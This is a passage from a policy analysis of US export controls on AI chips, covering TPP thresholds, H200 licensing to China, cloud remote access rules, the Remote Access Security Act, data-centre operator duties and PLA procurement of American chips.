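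BIS also appears to have fitted the numbers to products. The 4,800 threshold is just below the A100's 4,992. The 2026 limit of 21,000 is just above the roughly 20,900 of AMD's MI325X, and BIS describes the eligible class as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents". Fitting the numbers to products is practical, because everyone knows which chips the rule is meant to cover, but it is not evidence that military usefulness begins at 4,800 or becomes intolerable at 21,000. The test that Goodman and colleagues proposed for supercomputers would instead have started from the least computing power that a weapons programme needs.

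A TPP above 4,800 therefore shows that a chip is fast enough for the government to want some control over its destination, but not that it is a major or key element of anyone's military capability. The administration's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports this distinction. Within nine months, it blocked the H20, which was below the thresholds, and moved to allow exports of the H200, which was at more than three times the upper threshold.

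### Can a security control have a price?

The administration defends the H200 policy by arguing that controlled sales help the United States stay ahead. BIS called the change necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, and said that its conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued in 2025 that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Technopolis News reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar case in April 2026, saying that to "concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States.

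There is a coherent security argument for selling China some chips. If Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia's products, Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers and less money for research, and Washington can still cut off supply later. But the argument works only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent on American chips, and it is evidently trying to prevent that by approving imports case by case.

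The January policy is harder to reconcile with the reasons BIS gave for the original controls. In 2022 BIS pointed to China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. If selling to a civilian buyer therefore does little to ensure civilian use, the certificates of non-military use that the policy relies on are a weak safeguard. BIS could reply that customer checks and lists of remote users make the certificates more credible than they were, but it would need evidence that the checks work inside China, where American officials have little power to inspect.

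The security argument does not explain the 25 per cent payment to the Treasury. An H200 in a weapons laboratory does the same work whether or not the Treasury has collected the money, so the payment does not make a dangerous sale safe. The rule already caps how many chips China can buy, so the charge is not needed to limit sales. A higher price also makes Huawei's chips more attractive, which undermines the plan to keep Chinese developers on American hardware.

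The 15 per cent arrangement for the H20 also came close to violating both the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids fees for licence applications. A tariff on chips entering the United States is easier to defend legally because it is formally a tax on imports, even if the chips are known to be bound for China.

The larger problem is that the government has a financial interest in approving licences. If 25 per cent applied to the full $2.4 billion, the government took in about $600 million, all of it from sales that its own officials had to approve. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The report does not show that revenue was the motive. But licensing officers are supposed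 to judge whether a sale is safe, and an ally that Washington wants to join its controls, at a cost to the ally's own companies, may reasonably wonder whether companies can pay to get around the American restrictions.

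## Whether renting computing power counts as an export

The thresholds in 3A090 determine which chips need a licence when someone ships them. A customer abroad can also pay to use the same chips over the internet. In January 2009, BIS decided that providing computing capacity this way is not subject to the EAR.

Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) set out the reasoning in a letter answering an inquiry about cloud computing. The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology that someone sends. A cloud customer sends in data, the provider's machines process it and the results come back. The machines stay where they are, so the provider has not exported them. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software or non-public technical instructions, sending those is an export.

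The results could contain controlled technology, such as a weapon design. BIS said in the letter that the provider would not normally be the exporter of those results, because the customer gets the main benefit from sending them abroad. But the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States, so a customer outside the country cannot be the exporter either, and BIS did not identify anyone else who ordinarily would be.

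The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that customers use without downloading them. A foreign government office might need a licence to receive an American encryption program, but could use it on a server in the United States without one.

According to the 2009 letter, Americans still need a licence for any service, including cloud computing, that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But BIS did not require providers to ask about a customer's nationality, and the inquirer had said they could not see what customers were running. A provider in that position would seldom know enough for the restriction to apply.

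### The consistency argument

Once the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022, this position looked odd. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. The government restricts AI chips to deny China and certain other countries the capability that the chips provide.
2. Remote use of the chips provides the same capability.
3. The government should therefore control remote use in the same way as sales.

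Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, treats this inconsistency as the main reason for cloud controls. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, on the "dangerous export control loopholes" that China had used for years.

The first premise is less true than it was in 2022. BIS will now consider licences for H200s going to China, so the policy no longer denies Chinese companies all advanced chips. The argument is strongest for chips such as the B200, which BIS still presumes it will not license. Tencent has arranged to use B200s through a Japanese cloud provider.

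Treating rentals and sales consistently also does not determine which policy should change. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. Someone who accepts that could conclude that the government should restrict rentals, or that it might as well allow sales. To favor restrictions, they must also believe that denying the capability does more good than harm.

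Export law sometimes regulates access to knowledge rather than its movement across borders. This counts against one possible defense of the 2009 position, that export law concerns things crossing borders. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes a 2016 rule on encrypted files. An American company that stores controlled technical drawings on a server in Germany with strong enough encryption has not exported them. The export happens when the company gives someone abroad the means to read them.

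A drawing is an imperfect comparison for a rented chip, because someone who has read a drawing can remember or copy it, whereas a customer who stops paying for the chip can no longer use it.

### What possession adds

The second premise of the consistency argument, that remote use provides the same capability, is mostly true of training. A developer can train a model as well on rented chips as on its own, and can then download the weights. But Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a cloud provider can measure, limit and shut off a customer's use, while a seller cannot take back exported chips or control how they are used.

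Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how many operations a customer has run. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. At the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, though no real training run keeps every chip at its peak. A company that bought the same chips and used them for five years could run about 60 times as many operations, and the seller would have no record of them.

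This difference shrinks when the rental is long. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved computing power in South-East Asia under contracts of five to seven years, which is much of a chip's useful life. Who runs the data centre also affects whether anyone can watch or stop the customer. The table simplifies four arrangements open to a Chinese company.

| Arrangement | Who could cut off its use | What American officials could learn |
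|---|---|---|
| It owns chips in China | Nobody outside China | Very little |
| It owns chips in Malaysia | Malaysian authorities | Little without Malaysian help |
| It rents from an independent provider in Malaysia | The provider or Malaysian authorities | Whatever the provider records and shares |
| It rents from an American provider in Virginia | The provider or American authorities | The provider's records, and possibly more |

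Egan and Heim's point is strongest for the American provider and much weaker where a Chinese company owns the data centre, because that company would be metering itself. Even an independent provider cannot easily tell how much computing a customer uses in total if the customer spreads its work among several providers or rents through shell companies.

Cutting off access also does nothing about a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded, and only prevents the next project. If the provider acts during training, the customer may lose time and money, so metering helps most when someone monitors usage as it happens.

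Possessing the chips matters more for some military uses than for others. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site, whereas rented chips are good enough for training leading models and analysing intelligence. An army would be unwise to depend in wartime on a data centre that its enemy could disconnect. But it could train a model on rented chips and then run it on chips of its own, which can take far fewer chips than training.

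The consistency argument therefore gives the government a good reason not to ignore rentals, but a weaker reason to treat them exactly like sales. Renting a few hundred chips for a month from a provider that keeps records is less concerning than owning them permanently, but leasing a whole cluster for five years is much closer to buying it. Egan and Heim advise against a blanket ban and favour closer monitoring, with restrictions on large or risky customers.

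### Leverage, competition and intelligence

Tan also makes several arguments that do not depend on whether renting and owning are equivalent. One is that controlling rentals would give Washington more bargaining power. A Chinese company that can rent the best American chips has less reason to care whether it can buy slightly older ones. If rentals needed permission too, Beijing would value an offer to license chip sales more. Even without restricting rentals, Washington could use its authority to do so as a threat.

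China can also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing imposed broad restrictions on rare earths, though American tariffs also contributed. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. American weapons makers depend on magnets, and China controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet manufacturing, so a new restriction might harm the United States more than it helped.

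A related argument against early restrictions is that Washington can cut off cloud access only once. Waiting would let it act quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, while acting now would give up that option for a modest gain and encourage China to make its own chips sooner. This assumes the option will keep its value, which is doubtful. Tan says American leverage is already waning as Beijing pushes its companies towards domestic chips, and in the meantime Chinese developers keep whatever they train. The government can also restrict access by degrees, for example by lowering the amount of computing a customer may rent without a licence. The November 2026 rule has already used part of the option.

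The commercial argument for restrictions is that renting American chips helps Chinese developers match American models sooner, and perhaps more cheaply, and then win customers from American developers. Nvidia replies that access keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. American Action Forum warns that restricting remote access would probably limit AI development in the United States as well. Even if restrictions helped American AI developers, American cloud companies would lose business. Protecting one domestic industry while harming another is a poor reason for a security control unless security alone would justify it.

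Restrictions could also send customers to Chinese suppliers. A data-centre operator in Indonesia that has to investigate every customer may decide that Chinese chips are less trouble, and its government may resent American rules for data centres in its country. According to Tan, Chinese suppliers currently have a severe shortage of AI chips to export, so few operators could switch. The risk of losing customers is a stronger objection to permanent restrictions than to temporary ones, since the shortage may end.

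The intelligence argument treats Chinese use of American clouds as an advantage for the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan says they have the technical means to do so. American agencies might therefore learn how capable Chinese developers are becoming, which they could not easily do if the same work ran on servers in China.

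It is uncertain how much American agencies would learn. Tan leaves open whether the intelligence would justify the security risk, and thinks that Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because they know the US government can monitor more at data centres in the United States. If so, the customers with the most to hide are the least likely to rent there. The intelligence argument also gives little reason to allow rentals from a Malaysian company that American agencies cannot compel to cooperate.

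### Changing the statute

Congress could settle the matter by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) would do this by amending the Export Control Reform Act. It adds the "provision of remote access" to the activities that the government may control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It does not redefine "exports", although Tan describes it as doing so. Renting computing power would therefore still not be an export, but it could need a licence.

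The House and Senate versions differ a good deal:

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
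| Service | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Required finding | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |

The Senate definition would not cover staff of a Chinese company's American subsidiary who logged in from Seattle. The bill's examples of serious risks include training models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automate cyber-attacks or evade human control. Ordinary military uses, like designing a conventional missile, are not among the examples, but the bill introduces the list with "such as", which gives BIS some discretion to count other uses. The authority would expire after ten years.

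*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the Senate's definition of a service is too narrow. The definition covers a customer who rents bare machines and sets up the training, but not one who trains the same model through a managed service that handles the machines. IAPS would add managed services. The House wording appears to go further and include finished software used online, which could give BIS authority over access to American AI models as well as chips.

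Neither version would itself require a licence. BIS would still have to write rules on which items, customers and uses needed one, as Latham & Watkins point out.

The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It had passed an earlier version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate. Senators David McCormick and Ron Wyden, with two co-sponsors, introduced the Senate version in December 2025. Both current bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June 2026 the legislative trackers CongressDocket (*Remote Access Security Act*) and WTFVote (*Remote Access Security Act*) showed no further action on either. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a bill that has not passed both chambers by then must be reintroduced.

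### Controlling the chips by their use

BIS acted without waiting for Congress, through a November 2026 rule on data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. The rule is an end-use control and requires a licence for the chips, over which BIS already has jurisdiction, when the person sending or transferring them knows they are for such a data centre.

In 2023 CSET concluded that, because cloud computing was a service, BIS could control it only by restricting what Americans do for others. CSET was right that an end-use control cannot directly regulate a service, but it overlooked that a condition on the hardware can have much the same effect. In an earlier example mentioned in the 2009 letter, exporters could send certain powerful computers abroad without individual licences only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, "either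 physically or computationally". BIS decided that this condition was impractical for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.

The new rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys servers for local customers and a year later agrees to rent most of them to a company in Beijing. That change of end use is a transfer, so the operator may need a licence before the Beijing company can start work, even though BIS has not called the rental an export.

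The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), interprets the rule as one that substantially narrows the 2009 position but doesn't entirely overturn it. That seems right, since a provider whose chips and customers fall outside the rule can still rely on the old reasoning. The rule's treatment of past conduct is more troubling. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese companies remotely. Operators who had read the letters of 2009 and 2014 had good reason to think renting out computing power was lawful.

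### Data centres inside the United States

BIS presented the rule as a response to data centres "in third countries". The rule does not cover data centres on American soil, because its legal basis limits it to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A sale from Texas to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, and neither is a shipment to Virginia from a Taiwanese factory. An operator in Virginia that replaces an American customer with a Chinese one is not making a transfer either.

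The result is the same if the data centre's owner is Chinese. CSET gave the example of an Alibaba data centre in Virginia, which could buy controlled chips because nobody would be exporting them.

BIS might also be able to restrict these rentals through its controls on "U.S. persons", a term that includes any company located in the United States. CSET thought that BIS arguably had authority to stop U.S. persons from using controlled chips to provide services to Chinese customers, but Senator McCormick says that BIS has no authority to require a licence when someone trains models by remote access. CSET's view extends controls written for particular military and weapons-related activities, so a rule covering every Chinese customer would invite a legal challenge. Such a rule would also depend on what providers know about their customers, and CSET warned that foreign providers could avoid it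 by keeping Americans out of their sales teams.

Rogelberg reports an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft that American data centres supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The centre attributes most of that to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. That estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so the percentage is very uncertain. Some of this computing may serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent, rather than Chinese AI development.

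In another forecast in the same article, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese investment in the use of American data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, even 200,000 chips would cost about $5 billion a year to rent. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the larger one includes construction or several years of commitments.

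The gap may grow now that renting outside the United States is harder. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones, and recommended closing both routes together. That shift would defeat part of the November rule if the purpose is to deny China computing power. But if the government mainly wants to know what Chinese developers are doing and be able to stop them, it would be better off if they rented computing power in Virginia rather than Johor, provided that someone monitors how they use it.

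American providers currently have little obligation to watch for misuse. The Cloud Security Act, which Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in June 2026, would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help only when a provider had already noticed something wrong.

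## What cloud and data-centre operators must do, and what has been proposed

Operators of data centres abroad now have a firmer duty than American operators have, under the remote access rule, which added section 744.24 to the EAR on 19 November 2026. The rule covers data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

### How the remote access rule works

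Suppose an operator in Norway plans to buy 1,000 H100s from a Taiwanese server maker and rent them all to a software company in Hangzhou. Before November, neither the purchase nor the rental would normally have required a licence. Now the server maker needs one before it ships the chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the requirement as applying to data centres anywhere that serve such customers above a threshold. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries. Stan is right, because the requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and can apply to a data centre in Norway.

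The rule covers AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Morrison Foerster points out that the server maker cannot rely on the de minimis rule.

The server maker needs a licence only if, when it makes the sale, it has "knowledge" of the planned use, in the EAR's broad sense of the word. If the Norwegian operator's business plan names the Hangzhou company, the server maker clearly knows. If the plan mentions only "AI developers in Asia", the server maker has reason to ask more questions. BIS expects exporters, foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in the embargoed countries.

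A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Alibaba and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a test based on place of incorporation would miss them. The rule also covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company. A Singapore company in which a Beijing fund holds a 20 per cent stake presumably falls outside the rule if its headquarters and parent are outside China, but the operator has to find out about the stake before it can decide. Companies can also move their headquarters, as the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, did in 2025, from China to Singapore.

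After the sale, the Norwegian operator would itself need a licence to switch the chips from local customers to the Hangzhou company. A second-hand buyer who had no part in the original sale would need one too.

The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, the combined speed rating of the chips. An operator that splits the chips between two buildings can still exceed it, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents the Hangzhou company 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Bergen is over the threshold if it runs the two sites as one system.

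It is less clear how an operator with several Chinese customers should count their computing power. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity". Five Shenzhen start-ups each renting 200 H100s in the same building would together be well over the threshold, though each would be far below it. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on how the rule adds up computing power, and that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

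BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption against selling B200s to Chinese companies. The Hangzhou company would need a licence to buy a single H100, but it can rent several hundred without anyone needing a licence. The rule therefore treats renting as less dangerous than owning, which fits Egan and Heim's point that a provider can measure a customer's use and shut it off. BIS could use licence conditions to ensure that providers do so.

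Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's start, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so a slow review could force an applicant to cut off these customers. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". The threat to their chip supply gives the US government leverage over foreign companies that it would struggle to prosecute.

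The government issued the rule without first asking for comments, and Johnson says it cited the Export Control Reform Act as justification. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. The threshold could still change, but operators have to plan around the current one.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, because according to BIS they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could rent thousands of H100s in Norway to choose videos for its users, but the operator would need a licence if ByteDance trained a chatbot on the same machines.

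### Who wrote the rule

BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This was unusual, because BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and sends them to other departments for comment, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that the Commerce Department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to publish.

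That is a lot to infer from one line in a press release, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaints support it. He said that Commerce had stood in the way for months while other agencies pressed for action on chip exports and on Megaspeed, a company that built data centres in South-East Asia and rented computing power to Chinese technology companies. If McGuire is right, an agency that opposed the rule now handles licence applications under it, and has plenty of discretion because it reviews them case by case.

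### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to exceed the threshold, or about 95 servers at the usual eight chips per server. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes 334 of them, or between four and five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

The last column of the table estimates how much training each rental could support in 90 days if the chips averaged 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is reasonable for a large training run.

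| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 H100s | 4.7 million | 40 per cent | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 760 H100s | 12.03 million | Just over 100 per cent | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2,300 B200s | 83 million | 690 per cent | 16 × 10²⁴ |

The first row matches the size of the largest university clusters that the Centre for Future Generations called harmless. A university with a cluster that size could rent all of it to a company in Shanghai and still be well below the threshold. The last row roughly matches a deal that the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, in which the Shanghai company INF Tech arranged to use some 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Such a deal now needs a licence unless the chips only run recommender systems.

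The figure for 760 H100s comes from multiplying the number of chips by peak speed, utilisation and time:

**760 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. This estimate uses the developer's published figures of 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, and the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. At the same utilisation, 760 H100s could perform that many operations in about four months.

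Training a leading model would take far more than 760 H100s. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which 760 H100s would need more than 50 years to perform. The leading models of late 2026 probably took more.

The threshold is therefore far below what a customer would need to catch up with the leading American developers. It is closer to what a customer would need to train, in a few months, a model that would have been good two years ago. A government might reasonably want to restrict that, since an older model adapted for military work could still be useful, but the rule then also covers Chinese companies that are far behind the frontier.

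Because TPP measures speed, the threshold does not depend on how long a rental lasts. A customer that rented 750 H100s for five years could do about 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train 14 models like DeepSeek-V3, without the operator needing a licence. A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for a weekend would exceed the threshold, though it could do only about a seven-hundredth as much work. A limit on total operations over a year would distinguish these customers better, and providers already record chip-hours for billing. But a limit on speed is simpler to apply, because the server maker can add up the chips' TPP before shipping them.

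The limit also allows a lot of inference. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it was serving all its online users of V3 and R1 with about 1,800 H800 chips on average, producing 168 billion tokens of output in one day. A customer renting just under the threshold would have about 40 per cent as many chips, of similar speed. A military unit might need far less computing power than that to analyse intercepted messages or write malicious software.

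BIS says computing power at the level it restricts can train and run models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. This explains why someone might want a threshold, but not why it should be 12 million. Under the test Goodman and colleagues proposed for supercomputers, the government would have to show that important military work needs more than about 760 H100s, and that customers cannot easily get that much computing power by other means.

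### Earlier proposals and guidance

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify all their foreign customers. Providers and their foreign resellers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, verified customers' identities, and identified anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer or had substantial control over it. Providers would also have reported foreign customers whose transactions could result in a large AI model useful for cyber-attacks. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and appears to have gone no further. The order behind the identification duties, which President Trump signed in January 2021, is still in force, but President Biden's 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training, is not.

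BIS proposed a separate reporting rule in September 2024. American companies would have had to report every quarter on any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and on any cluster with fast internal networking and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster threshold is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s, or 133 times the threshold in the remote access rule. The reports were meant to inform the government about the largest domestic developers, so a much higher threshold made sense. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and the proposal has lapsed in practice.

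In May 2025 BIS published guidance on how sellers could recognise buyers who might divert chips. Its warning signs included a buyer with no history of buying advanced chips before October 2022, a data centre that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the servers, and a cloud provider that would not say where its customers were headquartered. BIS also warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider might need a licence if the seller knew that the provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models were for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance did not create a licence requirement, but it has mattered more since November, because a seller who ignored one of these signs will find it hard to deny knowledge.

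Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme is modelled on banking rules. Above a certain amount of compute, providers would verify customers, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government, which would adjust the threshold as technology changed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) went further and gave providers four roles. As securers, they protect the models and data that customers keep on their machines. As record-keepers, they collect information that governments can use to see who is doing large-scale AI work. As verifiers, they check that customers are doing what they say they are. As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

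No government has adopted either scheme in full. The remote access rule makes the operator an enforcer, since without a licence it must turn the customer away, and the rule's due-diligence duty requires some of the record-keeper's work. The verifier's role is harder to give to a company that earns money from the customer it is checking. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models themselves, so a rival might not want them to study its training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* is more persuasive on record-keeping, where the provider mostly hands over facts it already has.

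### Can providers carry out these duties?

A cloud provider can learn something about a customer's work without reading its code or data. When a language model is in training, thousands of chips exchange results in a regular rhythm, power use stays high, and the system writes large copies of the model's weights to storage at intervals. A model that answers users is busier when those users are awake. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers could use signals like these to classify workloads in broad terms.

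However, the exemption depends on the model's purpose, and recommender systems also need training. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai et al., Meta, 2024) described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters. Its architecture was related to that of language models, and its quality kept improving as training compute increased to about the scale of GPT-3. From outside, such a training run could look much like one for a chatbot. A customer could also use its chips for recommendations by day and train a language model on them at night.

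The provider can still catch crude lies. An online shop's recommendation system has to exchange data with the shop, so a customer that claims to run one but has almost no outside traffic is probably doing something else. Beyond that, the provider has to rely on the customer's word or inspect the workload.

Providers can identify the owners of large, well-known companies more easily than those of shell companies. A provider that rents to Tencent knows its customer is Chinese. A new firm in Singapore may belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, where no public register lists the owners. Even in the European Union, the Court of Justice ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. But rentals above the threshold are expensive. At $3 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $20 million a year. A provider should ask how a firm with no products or investors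 can pay that, and the answer may be more useful than another certificate of incorporation.

Splitting work between providers is the most serious weakness. Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s from each of six unconnected operators. No operator exceeds the threshold or knows about the others, so none needs a licence. Together, the company has 4,500 chips, enough for about four DeepSeek-V3 training runs in 90 days.

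Training across distant data centres is less efficient for the customer, because connections between them are much slower than those inside one. This loss of efficiency may be shrinking. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method of training in separate groups of chips that seldom communicate. With eight groups it matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data, though on models far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Inference and many small experiments need hardly any communication between sites.

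Banks face the same problem when a customer splits a large cash deposit into several small ones. They report suspicious patterns to a government office, which can combine the reports. Cloud providers would need a similar duty, such as reporting any rental of more than a few hundred H100s along with the customer's ultimate parent company. The government could then count chips by customer instead of by data centre. Without such reports, the threshold mainly stops customers who want all their chips in one place.

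### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers trust providers with trade secrets, medical records and unpublished research partly because providers promise not to look at them. A duty to inspect workloads would weaken that promise for every customer. The inspection tools would also give hackers a new way to break in, and a foreign government might suspect that inspection reports were going to American intelligence agencies.

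Defenders of these schemes reply that providers can do most of what is needed with billing records, chip counts and ownership documents. This is convincing for a rule based on size and ownership, but less so for the recommender exemption, which depends on what the software does. An independent auditor could examine the customer's system in confidence and tell the provider only whether it qualifies. The customer would still have to show its code to an outsider, but could avoid that by applying for a licence instead.

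The number of people affected also matters. The January 2024 proposal would have applied even to a student in Kenya renting a small server for a few dollars a month, so providers would have had to collect a lot of personal information about people who could not train a dangerous model. Customers at the remote access threshold are few, most are companies, and they spend tens of millions of dollars. Spending thousands of dollars to check one of them would be a tiny fraction of the contract's value.

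The costs fall more heavily on small operators, which may have no compliance staff. They could also lose their supply of chips by misjudging one customer. Some may refuse whole groups of customers who seem risky, as banks did in response to money-laundering rules. The remote access rule doesn't cover a Singaporean start-up with Chinese founders and no Chinese parent, but a nervous operator in Norway might still turn it away. BIS could reduce that risk by specifying which documents are enough to establish a customer's headquarters and parent, and by protecting operators who relied on them in good faith.

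## Whether AI computing power adds enough to military capability

An army that uses AI chips does not necessarily gain much from them. One purpose of the Export Control Reform Act is to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security. The old supercomputer controls had a similar first premise, that some important military work needs supercomputers. Whether AI chips would make such a contribution depends on what China's armed forces could do much better with a lot of computing power than with a little.

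In its November rule, BIS warned that advanced AI could help a foreign government develop more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms, and spread "weaponized disinformation".

These uses need very different amounts of computing power. At the rate DeepSeek disclosed in 2025, a single H800 chip could generate about 90,000 articles of 750 words a day, so a shortage of places to publish would limit a propaganda unit long before a shortage of chips did.

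Nuclear weapons design needs more computing power, and a different kind. Traditional simulations of an explosion use 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up, while AI models train on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H100 is good at both. The newer B300 is much faster for AI but does 64-bit arithmetic at about a fiftieth of the H100's speed. A traditional bomb simulation would therefore run better on the H100, even though the B300 has a far higher total processing performance (TPP). This makes a high TPP weak evidence that a chip is useful for nuclear work, although weapons designers can also train AI models to approximate parts of a simulation, which would suit the B300.

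### What the Chinese military buys

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests for bids. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. PLA units wanted software to help commanders choose targets, find ships and submarines, and make deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were fairly small, the deadlines were often three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to be experimenting, although it presumably keeps its most important projects out of public documents.

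According to McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, the PLA can benefit from American chips by using them itself or by using models that Chinese companies have trained on them. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek's models and offer "intelligent attack". Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

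Plenty of evidence shows that the PLA wants advanced American AI chips. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The A100 appears in 177 of them and the H100 in 58. One cyber unit required its A100-class servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it has an interest in the subject, but McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware. Jensen Huang has claimed that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. Relying on them may be unwise, but some PLA units have still sought them.

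The quantities are less impressive. The table compares four cases with the 12 million TPP at which the remote access rule begins to apply.

| Buyer | What it sought | Approximate share of 12 million TPP | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | 16 H100s | 2 per cent | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, January 2026 | Rental of two eight-chip H200 servers | 2 per cent | Adapting and training AI models |
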